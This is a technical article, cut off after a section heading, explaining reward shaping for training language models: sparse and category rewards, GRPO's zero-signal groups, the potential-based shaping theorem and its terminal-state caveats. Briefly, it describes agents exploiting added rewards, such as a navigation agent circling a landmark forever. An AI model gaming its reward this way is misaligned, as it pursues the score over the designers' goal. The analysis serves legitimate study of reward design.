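# Category-based rewards, potential-based shaping and policy invariance

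## What are sparse rewards, category rewards and reward shaping?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a rule or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, especially for mathematics, programming and factual questions, where a program can check the final answer against a known one. The simplest reward for these tasks, called a sparse reward, is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Some designers instead use category rewards, which assign one fixed value to a correct answer, another to declining to answer, and perhaps others to a hedged answer or a confident error. Reward shaping is the older practice of adding something to a base reward, usually to speed up learning.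 Its central theorem, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, concerns which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged.

### One question, two rewards

Suppose a model can answer a factual question with a guess that has a 30% chance of being correct, or reply "I don't know". Under the sparse reward, a guess earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer to discourage made-up answers. Under this reward, a guess earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average.

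| Reward | Guess | "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (1 / 0 / 0) | 0.3 | 0 | Guess |
| Three-value (+1 / 0 / −1) | −0.4 | 0 | "I don't know" |

Under the sparse reward, guessing is better than not answering whenever there is any chance of being right, not just at 30%. Even at 1%, a guess earns 0.01 on average, while not answering earns 0. Under the three-value reward, the better choice depends on the chance of being right. At 60%, a guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so answering is better again.

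The chance in this example is the correctness probability, *q*, which is the probability that the model's answer to a given prompt is correct if it answers. It depends on both the model and the prompt, and it may differ from any confidence the model states. For example, a model can state 90% confidence when *q* is 0.3. Abstention means declining to give an answer. A category reward is a fixed value given at the end of a response according to the kind of behaviour the response shows, and the reward table is the list of these values. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a table, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value for "I don't know" that the experimenter can vary.

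Any category reward can also be written as the sparse reward plus a remainder. For the three-value table, the remainder is 0 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This remainder is a shaping term, the general name for anything added to a base reward. So the theory of shaping applies to reward tables, at least in the sense that we can ask whether the remainder is the kind that leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

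### States, actions and returns

The Markov decision process is the standard framework for defining "best behaviour" exactly. At each step the system is in a state, which holds everything relevant to what happens next. It takes an action, receives a reward (possibly 0) and moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state.

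The return from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. There may be several optimal policies, because when two actions tie for best, a policy may take either or mix the two. Policy invariance therefore means that a change of reward leaves the whole set of optimal policies unchanged.

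In the 30% example, if every possible policy is allowed, the best reply to a factual question is the correct answer under both the sparse and three-value rewards. The two rewards favor different policies only when the comparison holds the model's knowledge fixed and varies whether it answers. That comparison is sensible for a model that doesn't know the answer, but it covers a smaller class of policies. Whether a change of reward counts as policy-invariant therefore depends on which class is considered.

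### Two views of a response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this as a decision process. The starting state is the prompt $x$. Each action chooses one token, and the next state is the current state with that token added, so the only randomness comes from the model's choices. A special token ends the response and leads to an absorbing state with no further reward. The reward for the whole response, $R(x,y)$, is given at that last token, and every earlier token earns 0.

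The alternative is to treat the entire response as one action, chosen once per prompt. *CPGD* (2025), which presents a training method for language models, calls the two formulations the token-level and the response-level decision process. The response-level process has no next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each response the model could give is like a lever that is pulled once and returns a reward.

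The two views describe the same model. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the current one. Han and Hu use no discounting, and then the expected return over the token sequence equals the expected reward of the whole response. With discounting the equality breaks, and by a lot. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a correct answer that ends on the 50th token is worth about 0.61 from the start, and the same answer on the 500th token about 0.007. A discounted objective would therefore favour short responses even though the reward table has no entry for length.

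The response-level view is usually enough to work out which behavior is best under a reward table, by comparing the expected values of the categories as in the 30% example. The token-level view matters for shaping. Potential-based shaping assigns a number to each state and adds reward based on how that number changes, and a half-written response is a state only if tokens are the actions.

### Why a group of equal rewards gives no signal

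The practical case for graded rewards comes from the training algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ responses (64 in the original experiments), and a grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

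where std is the standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage, and the update makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. A separate term, the KL penalty, charges the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the one from which training began. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average for that, which saves memory and computing time.

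If one of eight responses is correct, the sparse reward has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The correct response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is 0, and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations set the advantages to 0 in that case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the gradient then vanishes, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the model. The same happens when all eight responses are correct.

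If each response succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$ and eight responses, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that 43% of groups give no signal. The figure is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$. The sparse reward therefore often gives no signal on hard prompts, where the model has most to learn. When a group contains both successes and failures, the size of the GRPO step depends on how many responses are correct. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the step on a prompt with $k$ correct responses out of $G$ scales with $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is 0.5 when four of eight responses are correct and 0.33 when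 only one is.

Bansal and colleagues also measured the effect while training a small model to rewrite search queries. Their binary reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, while a graded reward that combined retrieval quality with a rubric from expert judgments varied within 44%. They separately report that every rewrite received zero reward in 18% of groups. If the 6.5% and 18% figures describe the same groups, then every rewrite succeeded in about three quarters of all groups, and the binary reward gave no signal mostly because the task was too easy.

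A medical study shows the opposite extreme. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart conditions. Each question came with a list of criteria, such as advising emergency care for possible heart attack symptoms, and a second model judged whether the response met each one. Training ran for 1,000 steps, each using a group of six responses to one question. The researchers then scored all 6,000 responses under eight candidate rewards. Under a binary pass/fail reward, only 21 responses (0.35%) received any reward. One response with a normalised rubric score of 0.92 received none. Since the 21 successes can fall in at most 21 groups, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have given GRPO no signal. Two graded rewards that the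 researchers designed were nonzero for 62% of the same responses.

That is strong evidence that a binary reward would have given this training run too little to learn from. It is weaker evidence that graded rewards work, because the study includes no run on the binary reward. The two rewards the researchers designed themselves raised accuracy on held-out questions from 0.362 to about 0.50. Another graded reward, a weighted sum of the criteria, raised it only to 0.396, which was not a statistically significant gain. Another gave a non-zero reward to all 6,000 responses, yet the model trained on it was statistically indistinguishable from the starting model. A model needs some reward to learn from, but what it learns still depends on what the reward favours.

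Category rewards help with silent groups, where every response gets the same reward, but in fewer cases than rubric scores do. Wei and colleagues consider a group of two responses, one abstention and one wrong answer. A binary reward treats both as failures, so the group provides no training signal. The three-value reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1, and the update pushes the model towards abstaining. But a group of eight wrong answers gets −1 eight times, which provides no more signal than eight zeros. Category rewards produce a signal only if the model's responses to the same prompt already fall into more than one category.

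*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several alternatives to a graded reward, including DAPO, which detects groups with equal rewards and resamples them, and RL-ZVP, which builds advantages for such groups from the model's uncertainty over each token. Resampling is attractive because it leaves the reward unchanged, but it takes a lot of computation when success is rare. At the rate in the medical study, a trainer would have to generate at least 47 groups on average for each one it could use.

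### Two reasons for adding reward

A designer may add reward so that the model learns the same behaviour faster, on the view that the sparse reward already describes the goal and the only problem is that it comes too rarely. Potential-based shaping is the classic tool for this. It adds the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the potential $\Phi$ is a number assigned to each state, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next. Under the conditions of the 1999 theorem, this term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, uses a term of this form for that reason. The term is meant to change how fast credit arrives and where it goes, while the outcome reward still determines which behaviour is best.

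A designer may instead add reward to change which behaviour is optimal. In the three-value table, for example, the sparse reward makes guessing optimal at *q* = 0.3, and the penalty for errors is meant to make abstaining optimal.

The two are easy to confuse because a reward added to speed up learning can unintentionally change the optimal policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard example of a navigation agent that receives a bonus for reaching landmarks along its route. The agent can then collect more reward by circling one landmark forever than by reaching its destination. Giving each bonus only once stops the circling, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action earns the most reward.

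Partial credit for medical answers can also change which answer is best. Suppose a model has two ways of answering a question with 18 criteria. A cautious answer always meets 17 of them. A bold answer meets all 18 one time in ten and otherwise meets none. Under a pass/fail reward, the bold answer has the higher expected reward, 0.1 against 0. If the reward is the share of criteria met, the cautious answer does better, 0.94 against 0.1. Most doctors would presumably prefer the cautious answer too. If so, the pass/fail reward was the wrong objective, and partial credit both corrects it and makes the reward easier to learn from.

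Whether policy invariance is useful depends on why the designer is adding reward. If the sparse reward already ranks behaviours correctly, invariance preserves that ranking while the added reward provides more training signal. But a designer who wants the model to abstain at 30% needs to change the ranking, so a reward that preserves the sparse optimum would be useless for that purpose.

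## What does the potential-based shaping theorem guarantee?

A designer who adds reward to speed up learning usually does not know which policy is best, since the training is meant to find it. The 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell makes potential-based terms safe even so. Let $F(s,a,s')$ be the reward added when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robusta*, restate the theorem in full. The added reward is potential-based if some potential $\Phi$ satisfies

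$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every transition. (At $\gamma = 1$ the formula need not hold in the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode.) The sufficiency half of the theorem is that a term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The necessity half is that for any other term there exist some transition rule and some base reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original.

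For example, suppose a robot stands three steps from an exit, the potential of each square is minus its distance from the exit, and there is no discounting. A step towards the exit earns +1 and a step away earns −1. The direct route earns +3 in total. A route with ten steps backwards needs thirteen forwards, so it also earns +3. The robot gets feedback at every step, but every route to the exit earns the same total.

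### Why the potentials cancel

Take a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ with base rewards $R_0, \dots, R_{N-1}$. The shaped return is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\left[R_i+\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\right] = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i R_i + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

For every state $s_i$ between the first and the last, arriving adds $\gamma^i\Phi(s_i)$ and leaving subtracts the same amount, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move an object depends on the start and end points and not on the path between them. If the path never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The shaped return is then the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$, and no action can change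 $\Phi(s_0)$.

The landmark bonus in the navigation example is not subtracted when the agent leaves. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle fell into the same kind of loop. With a potential and no discounting, a loop from $s$ back to $s$ earns a total shaping reward of $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$.

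The same cancellation works from any state and after any first action. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the optimal action value, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Behboudian and colleagues give the shaped version as

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The shift depends only on the state. If two actions in a state are worth 5 and 3 and the potential there is 4, their shaped values are 1 and −1. The first action is still better by 2, so a policy that picks the highest-valued action in every state makes the same choices as before.

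Potential-based shaping can help a learner even though it leaves the optimum unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why for algorithms that store an estimate of each action's value. He proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates come from the potential. The potential is in effect a first guess at the values, so shaping speeds up learning when the guess is good and slows it when experience has to correct a bad one.

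### The ranking of all policies

The cancellation proves more than the theorem states, because nothing in it requires the policy to be optimal. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from a fixed start $s_0$. Then for every policy, good or bad,

$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Subtracting the same constant from every policy's score preserves both the ranking and the gaps between scores. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore extends the guarantee to the order of all policies' returns. When the starting state varies, as prompts do in language-model training, the constant is the average potential over the starting states. This average is the same for every policy because a policy doesn't affect which prompt it gets.

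This matters when the model can't reach the best policy. In the earlier factual question, a model that doesn't know the answer can only guess or abstain. If the prompt has a potential of 0.2 and finished responses have a potential of 0, the sparse-reward values of 1 for the correct answer, 0.3 for a guess and 0 for an abstention become 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2. Guessing still scores 0.3 more than abstaining, because a potential-based term preserves the ranking within any restricted class of policies. A guarantee about only the best policy overall would not be enough, since an added term could swap guessing and abstaining while the correct answer stayed on top.

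### What necessity means

The necessity half of the theorem is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a building has two routes from entrance to exit, one through a library and one through a corridor, each two steps long. A designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for entering the library. No potential produces this bonus. The two rooms would need the same potential because stepping from either one to the exit earns no bonus, but they would also need different potentials because entering the library from the entrance earns 0.1 and entering the corridor earns 0.

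Whether the bonus changes the best route depends on the base reward and the building's layout. If there is no discounting and the corridor route is worth 1, the bonus raises a library route worth 0.5 to 0.6, and the corridor is still best. A library route worth 0.95 rises to 1.05 and becomes the best route. If every route passes through the library exactly once, the bonus adds the same amount to each, so the best route stays the same.

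The same construction works for any added term whose total differs between two routes that an agent can choose from the same start. If the base reward favors the route with the smaller added total, but by less than the difference between the two totals, the added term makes the worse route score higher. A term that is not potential-based will therefore mislead the agent in some environment with some base reward, though it may be harmless in the designer's environment.

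The designer fixes the added term first and the troublesome base reward comes afterwards, so a term that isn't potential-based can still be harmless for a particular base reward. Doubling every reward, for instance, adds a second copy of the base reward. That copy is usually not potential-based, yet doubling never changes which policy is best. Adding the same copy to a different base reward could change the best policy. The abstract of the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, states that other changes may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the decision process).

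How much does the designer have to assume? Jenner and colleagues show that partial knowledge of the environment may not help. The 1999 proof allowed for any transition rule, including one in which a robot on a grid teleports from one corner to the other. A designer can normally rule that out. Jenner and colleagues prove that bounded potential-based terms are still the only ones that are always safe, provided that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to them. (They assume discounting and treat a finished episode as a state that leads only to itself.)

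Text generation meets this condition, since each token produces its own next state. A designer knows exactly how a language model's states follow one another, but that knowledge alone doesn't make any further terms safe for every base reward. To show that another term is safe, the designer also has to use the base reward. The sparse reward is known, so a term that is not potential-based may still be harmless when added to it.

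### Episodes that end

The proof for endless paths relied on $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinking to zero. A language model's response ends after finitely many tokens, so this term remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that it can change the optimal policy because, unlike $\Phi(s_0)$, it depends on where the episode ends, and therefore on the actions.

His example has one state with potential 0 and two actions, each of which ends the episode at a different goal. The first goal has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$. The first is larger when $990\gamma > 100$, or $\gamma > 10/99$, which is about 0.101. Almost all discount factors used in practice are higher than this, so shaping would make the first goal optimal even though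 its base reward is 0.

| Goal | Base reward | Potential | Shaped reward at γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward with terminal potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state ends the episode. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last transition, but the sum of shaping rewards then still includes $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})$, the discounted potential of the second-to-last state. With a terminal potential of zero, the last shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which cancels everything the path had gained from rising potentials. An agent that reaches a potential of 50 just before the end loses 50 on the final step.

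The 1999 theorem still holds in such cases. It treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state, where shaping continues under discounting. At a goal $g$, each further step adds $\gamma\Phi(g) - \Phi(g)$, and the discounted sum of these rewards is $-\gamma^N\Phi(g)$, which cancels the leftover term. The problem arises when software stops the episode on arrival and never adds these rewards. In the table's example, an agent at the first goal would keep the 900 without receiving the negative rewards that should follow.

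A single terminal state doesn't avoid the problem when there is discounting, because $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ still depends on the length of the path. A positive potential at the end then favours short episodes. A time limit can also stop an episode in a state that other paths pass through, so Grześ sets the potential to zero only for the path that stops there. An example would be a response that reaches its maximum length and breaks off mid-sentence.

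A terminal potential of zero is always safe, but other terminal potentials can be harmless for a particular base reward. For example, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to choose a classifier's input features and rewarded it at the end with a score for the classifier's accuracy and robustness. The potential of each intermediate state was the same score for the features chosen so far, and $\gamma$ was 1. The added rewards sum to the final score minus a constant, so the shaped return is twice the final score minus that constant. The terminal potential isn't zero, so Grześ's condition fails, but doubling the score and subtracting a constant doesn't change how policies rank. If the potential had measured something else, such as how few features the agent used, shaping would have changed the objective.

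### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

Several researchers have tried to give designers more freedom than a fixed potential per state allows. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well, with the term $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$. The sum still telescopes, but each action's value shifts by its own $\Phi(s,a)$. If two actions are worth 5 and 3 and have potentials 4 and 0, their shaped values are 1 and 3, which reverses their order. To recover the original optimum, the agent must add the potential back before it compares actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) likewise makes invariance conditional on removing such potentials from the learned values. GRPO stores no action values, so this correction could not be applied there without changing the method.

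Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during learning. The shaping term becomes $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$, where the subscript is the time at which the agent is in the state. Cancellation requires only that the amount added when the agent enters a state equals the amount subtracted when it leaves. This condition can fail in software that reuses old experience with stored rewards, because the potential may have changed since those rewards were stored. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored experience and reward normalisation among the settings where a guarantee holds only under further conditions.

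In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method for automatically converting any advice, such as +1 for every move to the right, into a potential. The method learns $\Phi(s,a)$ during training as the long-run value of the *negative* of the advice. Once that estimate settles, $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the advice on average, so the agent receives roughly the bonus the adviser intended. They claimed that starting $\Phi$ at zero removed the need to add the potential back.

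Behboudian and colleagues found the error in that claim. Their derivation shows that at time $t$ the action values have shifted by the current potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$, so the initial potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$ gives the right correction only at the first step. They tested this on a grid of four squares, where reaching the goal earned +1 and a bad adviser gave +1 for every move away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent with the converted advice did not settle on the shortest path, even with more exploration, and this counterexample is enough to refute the claim of invariance. Adding back $\Phi_t$ restored the optimum. But when the adviser was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

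Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns values from the base reward and separately learns the value of the advice, which influences its choice of action with a weight that falls to zero over training. The method reached the optimum in the four-square grid even with the bad adviser, and it sped up learning with good advice in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. But they tuned how fast the weight fell according to whether the advice was good or bad, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method performs with advice of unknown quality.

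*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lets the potential depend on arbitrary variables, provided it satisfies a boundary condition, and derives a method for converting almost any reward so that adding it doesn't change the optimal policies. The method is intended for intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for things like visiting unfamiliar states.

### Every change that keeps the optimum

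All of these results concern terms that are safe for any base reward. If the environment and the base reward are both known, many more changes leave the optimal policies alone, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all of them. Let $R_1$ be the original reward and $R_2$ the new one. The two have the same set of optimal policies exactly when there is a function $\Psi$ on states such that

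$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality if and only if $a$ is an optimal action under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the next state, which may be random, and the left side is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of where the action leads. So $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward. A designer may choose any $\Psi$, pay the originally optimal actions just enough to reach it, and pay every other action anything less.

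This condition allows a wide range of reward changes, but using it requires knowing which actions are optimal, while using a potential-based term does not. The condition also preserves only which actions are optimal, not how the others rank. Suppose a single choice ends the episode and its three options give rewards of 5, 3 and 0. Changing the rewards to 5, 0 and 3 satisfies the condition, because the first option is still uniquely best. But for an agent that can't take the first option, the best choice is now the third instead of the second.

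Skalse and colleagues also note that practical algorithms often fail to find a global optimum, and suggest that it may therefore be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. They leave an exact characterisation of the reward changes that do so to future work, but they give one for the stricter requirement of preserving every preference between lotteries over whole trajectories. In a fixed environment, the only changes that meet this requirement are multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding a potential-based term whose potential is the same at every starting state, and altering rewards for transitions that can never occur. The starting potentials have to match because a choice between lotteries, unlike a choice between policies, can change the probability of each starting state.

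## Can a reward for the category of the final answer be potential-based?

A reward for the category of the final answer cannot be potential-based if the reward table assigns different amounts to two kinds of response to the same prompt, as such tables are meant to do. A potential-based term with a terminal potential of zero adds the same total to every response to that prompt.

### Why category values are not potential-based

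Let $b(x,y)$ be the amount that a reward table adds to the sparse reward when the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, such as −1 for a wrong answer under the three-value table. Without discounting, a potential-based term sums over the tokens of a response to

$$\sum_t \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(y) - \Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the potential of the prompt and $\Phi(y)$ that of the finished response. To reproduce the table, a designer has to set $\Phi(y) = b(x,y) + \Phi(x)$. With a prompt potential of 0, this puts −1 on every finished wrong answer, which breaks Grześ's condition that the potential be zero wherever an episode ends. If the designer keeps to that condition, the total is $-\Phi(x)$ for a correct answer, an abstention and a confident error alike. The potentials of half-written responses can't help, because they all cancel.

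The same result holds when the whole response is a single choice. An addition $B(x,y)$ that depends only on the prompt raises or lowers every response equally, so the best response stays best. But if $B$ is larger for response $y_1$ than for $y_2$, it can reverse their order, just as the library bonus could reverse the order of the two routes. The base reward only has to favour $y_2$ by less than the difference and pay far less for everything else. The only additions that are safe for every base reward are therefore functions of the prompt, and no table that separates categories is one of them. (Some tables still leave the optimum of the sparse reward in place, for reasons specific to that reward.)

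A reward term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. The same happens to a correctly built potential-based term if the trainer sums it over each response and gives GRPO only the totals. Potential-based shaping can help only if the training method gives separate credit to individual tokens or steps.

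### The finished response as a looping state

With discounting, the 1999 theorem allows any bounded potential on any state, so a category bonus can be written in potential-based form. But under the theorem, the finished response is an absorbing state, where later shaping rewards cancel the bonus.

Suppose a response has $T$ tokens, its finished state has potential $\Phi(y)$, and all other potentials are 0. The last token adds $\gamma\Phi(y)$, which is worth $\gamma^T\Phi(y)$ from the start. Every later step adds $\gamma\Phi(y) - \Phi(y) = -(1-\gamma)\Phi(y)$. The sum is

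$$\gamma^T\Phi(y) - (1-\gamma)\Phi(y)\sum_{k=T}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \gamma^T\Phi(y) - (1-\gamma)\Phi(y)\,\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = 0.$$

For example, suppose a response has one token, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Phi(y) = 1$. The model receives 0.9 when it finishes and then loses 0.1 at every step forever. Discounted to the start, those losses total −0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = −0.9, which cancels the initial 0.9.

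At $\gamma = 1$ the loop adds 0 at each step, so the bonus remains. But in the undiscounted version of the theorem, every episode ends in the same absorbing state. The single step from the finished response to that state subtracts $\Phi(y)$, which removes the bonus and leaves only a constant common to all responses.

Training software for language models takes the bonus back in neither way, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

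### A potential for unfinished responses

Potential-based shaping does have a legitimate use within a response. A natural potential for an unfinished response is the estimated probability that it will end in a correct answer. Suppose there is no discounting and the finished response has a potential of 0. The estimate is 0.2 for the prompt alone, 0.5 once the model has set up the right equation and 0.9 once it has solved it.

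| Step | Change in potential | Shaping reward | Shaping plus sparse reward, if correct | Shaping plus sparse reward, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Solves it | 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| States the final answer | 0.9 to 0 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Total | | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A correct answer still earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one. A response that goes wrong at the first step, where the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.05, gets −0.15 and then −0.05 at the end, for a total of −0.2 again. With the added reward, a step-by-step learner can see which steps improved the prospects before the answer is known. Even a poor estimate doesn't change the optimum. If the estimator gives 0.9 to a hopeless draft, the last step subtracts that 0.9.

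That last subtraction is easy to leave out because it looks like a penalty for finishing. Without it, the response in the table would get +0.7 in shaping reward whether or not its answer was right. More generally, the model would earn reward for drafts that the estimator scores highly.

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a potential of this kind that tracks length instead of correctness. At each token, their model predicts a number between −1 and 0 that moves towards 0 as the response nears its end. With $L$ tokens left, the training target is $-(1-\gamma^L)$, so at $\gamma = 0.997$ it is about −0.78 with 500 tokens left and −0.26 with 100 left. They set the potential to zero at the end-of-response token, so the added rewards sum to a constant for each prompt. They contrast this with a length penalty, which makes shorter responses part of the objective.

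Their argument assumes that the shaping term and the return use the same discount factor, but GRPO's return is usually undiscounted. If a trainer kept a discount factor of 0.997 in the shaping term but did not discount the return, each unfinished state would leave a positive remainder of 0.003 times the size of its potential. A term meant to mark progress towards finishing would then reward long responses. The proposal remains theoretical, since the researchers used their model only to steer and predict generation, not for reinforcement learning. They recommend keeping the predictor fixed in any such training.

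### A theorem about a bonus for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim policy invariance for a bonus on the finished response. They wanted to reward models for well-organised reasoning as well as correct answers. They trained a scoring model on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, all of which ended in correct answers, so that it would learn to judge the reasoning separately from the result. Their reward is

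$$r = r_v\left(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\right),$$

where $r_v$ is the sparse reward, $r_t$ is the score for the reasoning, $\sigma$ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. The theorem states that optimising this reward preserves the set of optimal policies of the sparse reward.

The proof in the paper's appendix treats the score as a potential on each partial response. The shaping terms cancel except at the two ends, and the potential of the prompt is 0, so the total is the potential of the finished response, which is the bonus. The derivation therefore depends on a nonzero terminal potential. The proof then follows the standard argument for a process without an end, in which shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential. For the finished response, this would require a future return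 of minus the bonus. But the episode ends there, so the model never loses the bonus.

A potential also has to be a function of the current state, but this one depends on tokens that the model has not yet written. It is nonzero only if the response ends in a correct answer, and a half-written response may still end either way.

A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose two responses to a prompt are both correct, and their squeezed scores are 0.9 and 0.4. Under the sparse reward each earns 1, so a policy that chooses either one or mixes them is optimal. Under the new reward they earn 0.98 and 0.88, so the set of optimal policies shrinks to the one that always chooses the first.

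A weaker claim does hold. If the model can always produce a correct answer, every policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the sparse one. This doesn't depend on potentials. It holds because the bonus only ranks correct responses among themselves, and even the worst of them earns 0.8, while an error earns 0. Optimal policies under the new reward produce the best-reasoned of the correct responses, which is presumably what Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted.

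But this weaker claim can fail when the model can't always be correct. Suppose a tidy method succeeds 85% of the time and has a squeezed score of 0.95 when it does, while a messy method succeeds 90% of the time with a score of 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the tidy method's average reward is 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.84 and the messy method's is 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.77, so the less accurate method gets the higher new reward. This value of $\alpha$ does limit the problem, because a less accurate method can get a higher average reward only if its success rate is more than 80% of the more accurate method's.

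This trade-off did not show up as a loss of average accuracy when Zhang, Li and colleagues trained three models with and without the bonus. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus for all three. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning and from 20.4% to 24.2% on mathematics. These gains are evidence that the bonus is useful, but not that it is policy-invariant, because a reward can help a model learn while also changing which policy is best. The training curves are consistent with this, since the reasoning score kept rising with the bonus but levelled off early under the sparse reward.

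### A potential difference without the final subtraction

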